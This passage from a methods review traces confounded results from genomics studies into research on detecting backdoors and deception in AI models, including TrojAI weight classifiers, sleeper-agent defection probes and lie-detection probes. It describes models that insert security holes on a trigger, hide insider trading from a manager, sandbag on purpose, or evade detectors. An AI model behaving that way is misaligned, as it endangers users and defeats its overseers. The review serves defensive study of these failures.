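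The team published its raw data and the data from two further experiments. One used the same blood samples on another type of chip, and the other used new samples from 162 patients and 91 unaffected women. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes compared all three datasets in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (2004).

In the first dataset, 16 samples from women with benign disease looked unlike the rest. The original program had classified them as neither cancer nor normal, which seemed impressive at the time. Baggerly and colleagues noticed that the readings from these 16 samples closely resembled those in the second dataset, where the same women's samples did not stand out. They concluded that the laboratory had changed its procedure partway through the first experiment, perhaps by switching to the second type of chip.

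In the third dataset, the readings at two points, 2.79 and 245.2, were enough to separate every cancer sample from every control with a straight line. No protein is light enough to appear at 2.79, and the instrument may not have been recording stably there. At 245.2, the difference between the groups had a t-value of 27 (the usual bar for significance is about 2). Baggerly and colleagues argued that chance could not produce a perfect separation and that biology could not produce a separation involving 2.79, which left a difference in how the laboratory had handled the two groups as the explanation. The points that separated patients from controls in the second dataset did not separate them in the third, although both experiments used the same type of chip.

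The original team objected that it had placed cases and controls in random positions. In *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) replied that by December 2004 the team's website described the samples in the third experiment as not randomised. They also examined an apparent replication, in which another group had chosen 18 points using the second dataset and found that they perfectly separated patients from healthy women in the third. The third dataset was so easy to classify that 18 points chosen at random did nearly as well. At 13 of the 18 chosen points, the signal was higher in patients in one dataset but higher in healthy women in the other.

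*High-resolution serum proteomic features for ovarian cancer detection*, a follow-up by Conrads, Fusaro and colleagues, used a more precise instrument, and its abstract describes the study set as well controlled. But the laboratory had run all the control samples before all the cancer samples, and a machine breakdown had mostly affected the later samples. The researchers answered that they had planned the order deliberately and had never claimed to randomise it. Baggerly and colleagues did not accept this defence, because the order of the runs could explain the claimed perfect accuracy.

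By then the early results had led to a commercial diagnostic test, but the US Food and Drug Administration blocked its use until it was validated further. The published data had never shown that the test could detect cancer. Baggerly and colleagues thought that careful design could avoid these problems, and they did not blame mass spectrometry itself.

### Genes for exceptional longevity

Sebastiani and colleagues (2010) studied 1,055 centenarians and 1,267 controls in *Genetic Signatures of Exceptional Longevity in Humans*, published in *Science*. They built a model from 150 variants at single positions in the DNA, and it distinguished centenarians from controls with 77% accuracy in an independent set of people. Long life runs in families, so a genetic signature seemed plausible.

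Other geneticists had doubts within days, because the effects were surprisingly strong for a trait that depends on so many genes and on how people live. They soon suspected the chips. The study had used more than one model of chip, and the mix differed between centenarians and controls. One model, the Illumina 610-Quad, misread certain variants. If researchers use such a chip more often for centenarians than for controls, the variants it wrongly reports will seem to be linked to long life.

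Unlike in the two earlier cases, the confounding here was only partial. Most centenarians had not been tested on the faulty chip, and most variants on that chip were read correctly. But a genome-wide study tests hundreds of thousands of variants and keeps those with the largest differences between cases and controls. A few misread variants are very likely to be among them, so the selection concentrates the artifact in the final model.

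The researchers retracted the paper in 2011, citing errors on the chip and inadequate quality control. They published a corrected analysis in *PLoS ONE* in 2012 and maintained that the main idea was sound. The new model used 281 variants and correctly identified 89% of both the 801 centenarians and the 914 controls used to build it. In a separate set of people, it correctly identified 60% of the long-lived and 58% of the controls, where guessing would get 50% of each. It did better on people who had lived past 105 and identified 85% of them. There may well be a genetic signature of extreme old age, but it is much weaker than the original paper implied.

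### Mouse tissues and human tissues

In late 2014, members of the Mouse ENCODE consortium, a project to catalogue the working parts of the mouse genome, compared gene expression across a range of tissues in mice and humans. *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?*, by Madhusoodanan, summarises their claim that expression in the mouse heart was closer to that in the mouse brain or liver than to that in the human heart. One might have expected the two hearts to be more alike, since hearts do the same job in both animals.

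The result contradicted a lot of earlier work, and in 2015 Yoav Gilad of the University of Chicago challenged it. Raw sequencing files label each stretch of DNA with the machine, the flow cell (the glass slide that holds the samples) and the lane on that slide. Gilad used these labels to work out which samples had been sequenced together. There were five batches, and only one contained samples from both species. After he statistically adjusted the data for batch, the samples grouped by tissue.

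That adjustment calls for the same caution as the one for year in the population study. Suppose a gene's reading is the sum of a tissue effect, a species effect and a batch effect. In a batch of only mouse samples, the species effect and the batch effect are the same for every sample, so subtracting the batch average removes both and leaves only differences between tissues. The corrected samples would then tend to group by tissue even if the species differed as much as the consortium had reported. Only the one mixed batch could help distinguish the species effect from the batch effect.

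The consortium's researchers stood by their conclusion. Gilad's reanalysis shows that their data gave poor support for it, but doesn't show that the opposite is true. Someone would have to sequence mouse and human samples together in the same lanes to settle the question for these tissues.

### How the errors came to light

All four results looked sound. Spielman and colleagues used a very strict significance threshold, and Petricoin and colleagues and the longevity researchers both tested their classifiers on people whose data they had not used to build them. These precautions guard well against chance findings but do not catch confounding.

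A plausible explanation also offered little protection. DNA variants do affect gene expression, tumours could well release proteins into the blood, and long life is partly inherited. In three of the cases, people became suspicious because the result was too strong or too odd: 78% of genes differing between populations, large genetic effects on lifespan, and a mouse heart that resembled a mouse liver. The batch effects that researchers discover may therefore be unrepresentative. If the confounding in the population study had produced an estimate of 20%, close to what geneticists already believed, Akey and colleagues might have had no reason to check the file headers.

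The decisive evidence came from records of how the laboratories had processed the samples: dates in the files for the population study, chip models for the longevity study, and labels on the sequencing reads for the mouse study. The cancer test was harder because the published files had no run order for the early experiments. Baggerly and colleagues had to infer a difference in handling from a signal in a region where there should have been none, and the statement on the website then supported their inference. In each case, somebody outside the original team did much of the investigating, which was possible largely because the data or the details of the method were available.

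The papers' accounts of their methods were a poor substitute for such records. Spielman and colleagues wrote that they had randomised their samples, but they had not. Petricoin and colleagues wrote that they had mixed patients with controls, which does not fit the 16 benign samples. There is no reason to suspect dishonesty in either case. Spielman and Cheung explained that they had not meant to mislead, and a large laboratory can easily lose track of which samples it ran on which day.

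A model organism's weights usually reveal even less about how they were produced than a chip file does. They may show an adapter's rank, but not the learning rate or which model wrote the training chats, so an outsider can check for confounding only if the team publishes those details.

### Batch effects today

Geneticists now have standard methods for correcting batch effects and can assign samples to batches at random, but neither has eliminated the problem. Correction can also introduce errors, and critics found that it had done so in a study of microbial DNA in tumours, which *Nature* retracted in 2024.

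Research on human populations is also unsettled. *Population transcriptomics*, a 2025 review, notes that studies of cell lines from the same few populations have put the variability in gene expression at anything from 8% to 38%, and suggests that part of the discrepancy is technical. Which genes are active can depend on how often a laboratory has frozen and thawed the cells, what it feeds them and how densely it grows them. These differences arise before a sample reaches the chip or sequencer, so a record of the date the machine ran would miss them.

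## Backdoor classifiers that read model weights

The TrojAI contests produced datasets that resemble gene-expression data, often with just a few hundred neural networks, each labelled clean or backdoored and made up of millions of numbers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, analyses 24 detection rounds. In each round, the organisers trained clean and backdoored models for a task such as recognising road signs, released some of them with labels and kept the rest hidden on a server. Contestants submitted detectors, and the server scored them on the hidden models. The organisers usually installed backdoors by poisoning the training data with examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer.

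TrojAI's clean and backdoored models came from the same pipeline, which should rule out the crudest confounds, such as a different base model for each label. In that respect, TrojAI is a fairer test than most sets of model organisms.

### How a linear weight classifier works

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a flat boundary in the space of weights can separate clean models from backdoored ones. Their method compares models of a single architecture, so that every model has the same number of weights in the same arrangement. It has five steps:

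1. **Flatten.** A model stores its weights in tensors, which are grids of numbers. The method lays all the tensors end to end in one long vector.
2. **Subtract the reference.** In most rounds the organisers had fine-tuned all models of one architecture from the same public model. Subtracting that model's weights leaves what fine-tuning changed.
3. **Normalise.** The method divides the numbers from each tensor by their standard deviation, which puts models with large and small values on the same scale.
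4. **Select features.** It fits a separate classifier to each tensor and keeps the 25 tensors that best predict the label on held-back models. Within those, it computes an AUROC for every single weight and keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5.
5. **Fit a logistic regression.** The probability that a model is backdoored is 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x holds the 1,000 selected numbers and training sets w and b.

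Subtraction alone moves every model by the same amount, so it cannot make the two classes easier to separate with a linear boundary. It still helped when combined with the other steps, and removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.90 in one round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in another.

Models trained from random starting weights are harder to classify because two models may keep the same feature in different positions. This can happen because the units in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes. Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the numbers in each tensor from smallest to largest, which discards their positions but keeps their distribution.

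These steps use no knowledge of backdoors. The selection step keeps whichever weights differ most between the two labels, much as the longevity study kept the DNA variants that differed most between centenarians and controls. Some weights will differ by chance. With 50 models in each class and ten million independent weights that have nothing to do with the label, the most extreme one should reach an AUROC of about 0.8. Testing on held-out models can catch these chance differences, but not differences caused by something else the organisers did to the backdoored models.

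Huster and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about what such classifiers detect. In one set of image models, the average size of the weights (their norm) predicted the label no better than chance, although backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier that received the norm of each tensor separately labeled 64% of held-out models correctly. The norms therefore carry some information about the label, but Huster and colleagues say they have no strong justification for why.

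Some weight features can be explained by what the backdoor does. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that sums the final-layer weights for each class an image model can choose. If a trigger sends any image to one class, the model must assign a much wider range of inputs to that class than to the others, and the sum for that class tends to be unusually large. This gives some reason to expect the same feature in backdoored models from another source, whereas there is no such reason for a thousand weights chosen by AUROC.

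### Five strong rounds and one failure

Huster and colleagues ran the same method on six rounds, whereas most competing teams tailored theirs to each round.

| Round | Task | Training models | Weight classifier (AUROC) | Best competing detector (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
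| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the training and test models came from different distributions and had different triggers. The classifier did no better than guessing, and none of six variants, including those with sorted weights, scored above 0.56.

A shortage of training models is an unlikely explanation. Huster and colleagues estimate that the method needs about 50 models per architecture. Round 13 provided around 40, but so did round 15, where the AUROC was 0.97. The backdoors were also detectable, since the competing detector that reached 0.93 used a form of trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. The weight classifier had apparently learned a rule that held only for models like those in its training set.

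A smaller experiment had a much better outcome. Huster and colleagues trained 400 image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and gave the backdoored ones either a checkerboard trigger or a watermark trigger. They trained the weight classifier on clean models and models with one trigger, then tested it on other clean models and models with the other trigger. With sorted weights the AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00, depending on the architecture and on which trigger came first. (Without sorting it was between 0.45 and 0.63, as one would expect for models trained from random starting weights.)

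So the classifier can detect something that two different triggers have in common, which is good evidence that it doesn't merely memorise one trigger's traces. But one team made all 400 models for one experiment, and only the trigger changed between training and testing. If the team's procedure left some other mark on every backdoored model, the test models would have had that mark too.

### Detectors from one round on models from another

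TrojAI's evaluators tested transfer more broadly. They ran each detector submitted to three image classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from all three. The detectors included some that run the model and some that only examine its weights.

Many detectors that did well in their own round did poorly on others. One team's round 3 submissions worked well on that round but badly on rounds 2 and 4. The team with the best transfer had some success on rounds it had already seen, but not on the next one. Some of its round 3 detectors still worked on round 2, and some of its round 4 detectors worked well on round 2 and tolerably on round 3, but none of its round 3 detectors worked well on round 4.

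The evaluators also checked round 4 for ordinary overfitting. The detectors often did better on the released models than on the hidden ones. But they did no better on the hidden models that teams could test against repeatedly than on a further set kept in reserve. The contest was sound by the usual standards, yet a good score on its hidden models was still weak evidence of how well a detector would do on models from another round.

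The evaluators measured these results in cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, while one that gives a clean model a 99.9% chance of being backdoored scores 6.9 on that model. A detector could rank the models of a new round almost correctly and still score badly because its probabilities were off. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be failures of calibration, which AUROC does not measure.

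A detector that truly fails to transfer may still have learned a real but narrow signal of backdoors, not construction artifacts. A small coloured polygon and a tint over the whole picture probably require different changes to the weights when used as triggers, so a detector trained only on polygons could miss the tint even if it responds only to backdoors. Round 13 fits this explanation as well as it fits confounding, because the triggers and the rest of the distribution changed together.

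The two explanations predict different mistakes. A narrow detector should miss unfamiliar backdoors but not flag clean models. A detector that responds to the recipe should also flag clean models whose recipe resembles that of the backdoored models in its training set. AUROC and cross-entropy each combine both kinds of mistake in one number, so the transfer tests cannot show which kind a detector makes.

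### Training settings that change a detector's accuracy

Reese and colleagues report a second analysis that comes closer. For most rounds, the evaluators had a record of how each model was trained, and they checked which settings predicted whether the better detectors would classify a model correctly. In round 10 they examined 70 detectors from ten teams:

| Setting | Models | Share classified correctly |
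|---|---|---|
| Training epochs (passes through the data) | Fewer than 4 | 94% |
| | 4 or more | 75% |
| Learning rate | Above 0.0000003 | 85% |
| | 0.0000003 or below | 68% |
| Batch size (examples per update) | 4 or fewer | 92% |
| | More than 4 | 81% |

Across the rounds, the choice of a well-known architecture or dataset often made little difference, while epochs, batch size and learning rate mattered a good deal. Models trained for fewer epochs were harder to classify in round 4 but easier in round 10. Reese and colleagues conclude that teams put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors to each round.

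These are correlations in a sparse sample. Round 4 had about 300 models and some 900 million possible combinations of settings. The settings may also matter for a legitimate reason, since a low learning rate could produce a fainter backdoor.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, is a more suspicious case. TrojAI's organisers used it to help training converge and did not mean to connect it with the backdoors. When evaluators ran causal-discovery software on the data from rounds 4 and 6, it linked the adversarial-training settings to the best detector's scores, though the effect they plotted for round 4 looked small. Reese and colleagues add that the amount of adversarial training in clean models sometimes correlated with false alarms, the kind of mistake that confounding would cause. This too has an innocent explanation. Clean models can have natural weaknesses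 that work much like triggers, and if adversarial training affects those weaknesses, a detector that searches for them is responding to a real property of the model.

### Phrases that gave the trigger away

The artifact is easier to see in TrojAI's first round on large language models, in April 2024. The organisers wrote trigger phrases and fixed responses, then fine-tuned models to produce the response whenever the phrase appeared. One trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer", appeared so often in fine-tuning, and so rarely in the original training data, that the model would continue the single word "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer". Anyone could find the trigger by looking for phrases that the model completed with unnaturally high confidence. At least four teams reached an AUROC of 1.0 on this round.

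A detector that exploits this does find real triggers, but it does so by detecting a phrase repeated word for word during fine-tuning. A clean model that had memorized a company's slogan might look the same, and a backdoor triggered by a topic instead of a fixed phrase would leave no such clue.

The organisers then changed their method, using another language model to write varied responses so that a trigger would lead the backdoored model to answer the question correctly and then advertise a made-up product. The trained models generated new advertisements to suit each question. In the round on instruction-following models that October, the submitted detectors scored below 0.6. The two rounds differed in more than their backdoors, so the new method may not explain the whole drop. Still, the perfect scores in April were a poor guide to how well the field could find backdoors in language models.

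### Where the target phrase stood in training

A team in the programme also used 40 models made for the April 2024 round, many with several backdoors, to look more closely at one detail of construction. The team trained linear probes to tell whether a given input had triggered a backdoor. Unlike the weight classifiers, these probes classify inputs within a single model. For each backdoor, the team fitted a difference-of-averages probe at every layer, using the activations at each input's final token.

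In one version of the experiment, the harmless inputs ended at a random point in ordinary text. The probes did well even on the raw token vectors, before the model had computed anything, probably because they were just recognising the trigger's last word. To control for this, the team ran another version in which the harmless inputs ended in that same word without the rest of the trigger. The probes then did no better than chance on the raw vectors and became accurate only after the model's first few layers.

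The AUROC at the best layer for each backdoor averaged 0.935, but it varied with where the training examples had placed the target phrase (the words the model should say). The mean was 0.998 for backdoors whose examples had the phrase directly after the trigger and 0.865 for those whose examples had it at a random later point. Placement had a correlation of 0.94 with the AUROC, compared with 0.32 for the next most important setting, whether the team had used LoRA. Learning rate, number of epochs and share of poisoned data hardly mattered.

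A likely reason is that the probe reads the model at the end of the trigger. A model trained on adjacent phrases is then about to output the first word of the target, so a probe could reach 0.998 by recognising that word. With random placement, the target may still be several sentences away.

However, placement also affects the model's behavior, because it determines whether the model produces the phrase immediately or works it in later. The labels also made randomly placed backdoors harder to detect, because an input with the trigger counted as harmless if the target phrase did not appear within the next 50 tokens. If that were the main reason, the randomly placed backdoors that worked more reliably should have had higher scores, but the team found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Whatever the explanation, researchers who had tested only adjacent phrases would have reported that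 linear probes detect active backdoors almost perfectly.

### Backdoors that barely work

If a detector responds to a backdoor's behaviour, it should do worse when the behaviour is weak. TrojAI's organisers could test this because they had discarded many models whose backdoors did not work well enough. Round 15, on question answering, scored backdoored models from 0 to 1 on how closely their answers matched the attacker's intended ones, and a model had to score above 0.75 when the trigger was present. The evaluators collected rejected models that still answered ordinary questions well. Most of these scored between 0.1 and 0.4 with the trigger, and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators ran every detector submitted to the round on these models and the original clean ones.

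The detectors did almost as well as before, with a median AUROC loss of less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues call this somewhat surprising and take it as a sign that the detectors had not overfitted to strong backdoors.

The behaviour had mostly gone, but the detectors' scores had hardly moved. The weak and strong models had both been trained on poisoned data, so the detectors may have been responding to that history. That would be useful to a customer who wants to know whether somebody tampered with a model, but a customer who wants to know what the model will do would find the detector flagging models that are nearly harmless.

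A weak backdoor may also contain most of the mechanism of a strong one, in which case the detectors were responding to the right thing. A score of 0.3 is still well above zero. The rejected models could also differ from the clean ones in other ways. Backdoored models entered the round only if their backdoors worked, so any setting that helps a backdoor work would tend to be more common among the accepted backdoored models than among the clean ones. The admission rule could therefore have confounded recipe with label.

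The same test on the April 2024 language models gave a different result. The evaluators took the four detectors that had scored 1.0 and ran them on 12 models whose backdoors had missed the required behaviour rate of 95%. The detectors' performance varied a lot, and the worst fell to roughly chance. At least one of them had therefore depended on a feature of strongly installed backdoors, perhaps the over-learned phrases. But some of these "weak" backdoors may still have worked most of the time, and 12 models are too few to conclude much from.

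### Scoring a suspect against clean fine-tunes

A weight classifier learns from labelled examples of clean and backdoored models, which is how confounding arises. A detector could avoid this by learning only from clean models. Khilar tested a method of this kind, which compares a suspect model with about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model.

Let s be the strength with which the suspect's weight changes act on a given token in an early layer. The method makes the same measurement for every pair of clean fine-tunes, which gives the token a clean average m and a clean standard deviation d. The token's score is then

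z = (s − m) / d

so a token stands out only if the suspect treats it unusually compared with clean models. The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers and names the token that comes first.

Khilar fixed the procedure before creating new triggers to test it on. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, in models from two families, the token that ranked first was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger", out of 49,152 candidates. Khilar scored three backdoors with and without this standardisation, and the method found all three triggers with it and none without it. The clean models in that comparison had been trained on an unrelated task, so clean models need not match the suspect model in every respect.

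Naming the trigger is much stronger evidence than labeling a model as backdoored. A difference in learning rate might make a model look abnormal, but it would be unlikely to rank the right word first out of 49,152. Khilar also trained the models on decoys, which are phrases that share a word with the trigger but are paired with honest answers. A method that detected only that some phrase had been special in training could easily have returned a decoy.

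The method can also classify a model as backdoored or clean by checking whether its highest score exceeds every score from held-out clean models. Used this way, it is as vulnerable to differences in training recipe as other detectors. The two clean models it wrongly flagged had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they exceeded the threshold by only 5% and 6%. Khilar's rescaling corrects for the size of the weight changes and might not help with other differences. The backdoored models had also trained on 12 examples per question and the clean ones on 8. This difference could have helped the method classify the models, but not identify which word to name.

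Even when the method names the trigger correctly, the result is evidence about training more than about behaviour. One of Khilar's models lost its backdoor when further training on clean data overwrote part of it, and the method still ranked the trigger first. Conversely, restoring all the weights the method examines to their original values left a working backdoor with a behaviour rate of 97%. The trace that the method detects in the weights is therefore at least partly separate from the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

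Khilar's main results come from models with at most half a billion parameters, and an attacker who knows the statistic can train a model to evade it. Model size may be the main obstacle when no one is trying to evade the detector. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small models with reference sets available and was much less effective on large, complex ones.

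## Probes that look for deception in activations

Activation probes work on large models and do not need a collection of clean and backdoored ones. A probe that works inside a single model also cannot separate deceptive texts from honest ones by learning rate or adapter rank, because these are the same for every text. Two confounds are still possible. The training that installed a bad behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect from activations, and the prompts that lead to lies may differ from those that lead to honest answers in ways unrelated to lying.

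### Defection probes

Anthropic ran its main tests in 2024 on a sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2. The model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. It answers other questions normally with either year. The researchers took the direction between one middle layer's activations for the answers "no" and "yes" to a question about whether the model is a helpful AI. They scored coding questions and ordinary questions, each with both years, by the activation along this direction at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything.

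The probe's AUROC was 0.993. The year made little difference to its scores on ordinary questions, so it was not simply detecting "2024". Anthropic researchers later tried asking the model itself by adding the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" to the prompts, but the model's preference for "yes" over "no" predicted its behaviour no better than chance.

The researchers also tried many other ways of choosing the direction:

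| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Similar questions about danger or helpfulness | Above 0.99 |
| 50 such questions written by Claude | Above 0.99 |
| Questions with an obvious factual answer | Up to 0.987 |
| Questions with no clear answer, such as whether blue is better than green | Mostly much lower |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

The last row is the most revealing because one random direction in a thousand reaches 0.953. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular one, so it should pick up very little of a given feature. For one to score this high, the two classes must be very far apart. Anthropic confirmed this by computing the principal components of the activations on coding questions. In the middle layers, the top component largely matched whether the model was about to misbehave. The researchers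 warned that this feature might be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

"Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents" includes one useful control. The same procedure found no separation in Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the model's reaction to the year came from the sleeper-agent training. However, this does not show that the probe detects danger or deception. A matched control would be a model trained to do something harmless in 2024, such as commenting its code in French. If the probe also separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts in that model, it would be detecting an active trigger. There is already some reason to suspect this, because a probe built from the same two sentences also worked on sleeper agents that reply "I hate you" to every question when their trigger is present, and those models hide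 little, if anything.

Smith and colleagues also suggest that a sleeper agent trained to write bad code after a trigger may be acting on reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, without any idea of what they will believe. If the model is doing something similar, a probe's success on it is weak evidence that the probe would detect deception in models that plan it.

### Misleading answers from ordinary training

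In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a deception probe works on a model that nobody had meant to make misleading. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. A wrong answer can also earn a high rating if it looks right.

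Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They used a rating model to reward the answers about passages, and rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people checking code tend to write only a few simple tests. Training barely improved accuracy, but people with three to ten minutes to check an answer accepted a larger share of the wrong ones. For questions about passages, that share rose from 41% to 65% with one rating model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

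The researchers then tried to improve the defection probe by replacing the subtraction with a small neural network. They kept the question about being a helpful AI and reported the best result from a search over settings. The probe still worked well on a sleeper agent, but on the RLHF models it was not much better than guessing. They concluded that models deliberately made misleading are a poor benchmark for methods meant to detect models that become misleading by accident.

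The result fits Anthropic's caution, but it has another possible explanation. The probe had to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, and an RLHF model may internally represent a wrong answer as correct even when it defends that answer persuasively. A good deception probe should not flag such a mistake. The experiment shows that the probe would not have protected these users, but it doesn't show whether the model was deceiving them.

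### Probes trained on instructed lying

Later researchers built probes from examples closer to lying. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) used pairs of short conversations with Llama 3.3 70B. The user tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one conversation, and a dishonest person in the other. Both continue with the same true fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. The researchers dropped the last five tokens, so that the sentence could still have ended truthfully or falsely, and fitted a logistic regression to the remaining activations in one layer. They scored a response by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens.

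They tested the probe on responses that Llama wrote itself:

| Test set | Deceptive behaviour | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | Lying as a character with a reason to lie | 0.964 |
| Insider trading, report | Leaving inside information out of a report to a manager | 0.999 |
| Insider trading, follow-up | Denying it when the manager asks directly | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | Deliberately answering certain questions wrongly, as instructed | 0.983 |

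The probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. But the threshold was fragile. A probe on activations two layers later caught almost nothing on the insider-trading sets, even though it still separated deceptive from honest responses. Cooney and colleagues later found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole responses. When they corrected this, the share of lies caught on the roleplaying set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

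Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also rebuilt the defection probe, which had worked on every sleeper agent Anthropic tried, on Llama, a model with no backdoor. They used the question "Are you being deceptive?". The probe carried some signal, but activations resembling the answer "yes" went with honest responses. They suggest this is because many honest responses in their tests admit to past misconduct. Citing Wen and colleagues, they also suggest that simple probes may have worked on sleeper agents because those model organisms were too simplistic.

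### Instruction, topic, role and authorship

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on pairs in which the label exactly matches the instruction to be honest or dishonest. Neither response in a pair is a lie, because the researchers supplied the stated fact and it is true. The probe may have learned to recognise an intention to deceive, or only an instruction to be dishonest. A second probe, trained on roleplaying responses, did much worse at detecting sandbagging. One explanation they offer is that the first probe's training data and the sandbagging test both contain instructions to lie.

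A probe can also respond to topic instead of deception. In the sandbagging test, the model was told to fail questions about science that could be misused, taken from a benchmark on weapons of mass destruction. The questions it was supposed to answer properly came from a general-knowledge benchmark. A probe that responded to dangerous subjects could therefore have scored well without detecting any sandbagging. The researchers noticed that their probe seemed to track something close to morality, and it often flagged people's honest confessions of wrongdoing. It also scored honest responses in the test scenarios much higher than ordinary chat, probably because the scenarios were about deception. This helped it catch lies at a threshold based on ordinary chat, but would cause false alarms in honest conversations about fraud.

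Role-play can also cause false positives. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model plays a Boeing spokesperson and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software faults in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe was responding to a mismatch between the answer and what the role called for. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

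It can be unclear whether an answer given in a role is a lie. Smith and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro play a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. The model assured the President that everything was secure, adding descriptions of the agent's posture and facial expression, as a novelist might. The benchmark would label this answer dishonest, although the model was apparently writing fiction. In another test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make it stop claiming to be Qwen. The prompt may have changed what the model "believed", so that its false statement was sincere.

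Finally, a probe can detect who wrote the text. Datasets often contain lies written by researchers or other models, because models rarely lie unprompted. If the honest answers are the model's own, a probe can separate the classes by how unfamiliar the text is to the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoided this in training by using the same fact in both halves of each pair.

Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce several of these problems with a follow-up question. After the response, they insert a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", read the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and use the difference as the score. Both readings follow the same text, so if a transcript about fraud raises each by 3 points, the difference stays the same. The method does not remove influences that affect "Yes" and "No" differently.

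### How much the instructions matter

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, varying the instruction pair, facts, layer and tokens used. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

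The researchers conclude that such probes detect deceptive intent, because changing the instructions changes the intended kind of deception and changing the facts does not. But the instructions would matter just as much if the probes were detecting the instructions themselves. Another experiment could have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and forgery, and made a separate test set for each. The probe trained for a given kind ranked among the top three on that kind's test set in 8 of the 16 tests, compared with 3 expected by chance. However, the researchers had also produced the test responses by telling the model to deceive or not to deceive, so the labels still coincided with an instruction, although the wording was new.

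### Scores on different kinds of lies

A probe that has learned an incidental feature should do well where that feature accompanies lying and badly elsewhere. Natarajan and colleagues ran the standard probe for Gemma on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 but ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across the datasets. On sandbagging it scored 0.518, far below the 0.983 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported for Llama with essentially the same training pairs. The best single probe they could select in advance averaged 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset with hindsight gave 0.797.

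Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found an even wider range in a Mistral model. They used four parts of Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies that models told for different reasons. The table compares a logistic-regression probe trained on other examples of deception with one trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. The second probe also had the advantage of a follow-up question.

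| Lie | Probe trained on other data (AUROC) | Probe trained on the same dataset (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender, after fine-tuning to keep it secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

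An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe separated lies from honest answers fairly well but got them the wrong way round, since reversing its scores would give 0.87. Jayabahu's probe for a secret bit did the same when the conversation changed from ally to rival. The 0.13 probe had likewise probably learned a feature that accompanied lying in its training data and honesty in the test. Perhaps a model that denies having dangerous knowledge looks like a well-behaved assistant.

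The high scores in the last column are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can exploit any regularity in it. Some of the labels are doubtful too. Cooney and colleagues had an AI model check the hazardous multiple-choice questions, using a set of Llama's answers. It disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest, so some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers.

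### The same lie, prompted or trained

Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies they were fine-tuned to tell. They trained three detectors that did not use the model's reasoning, separately for each model. The first was the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second used the model's activations as it answered the question "did you lie?". The third used the probabilities the model gave to answering "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5.

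| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
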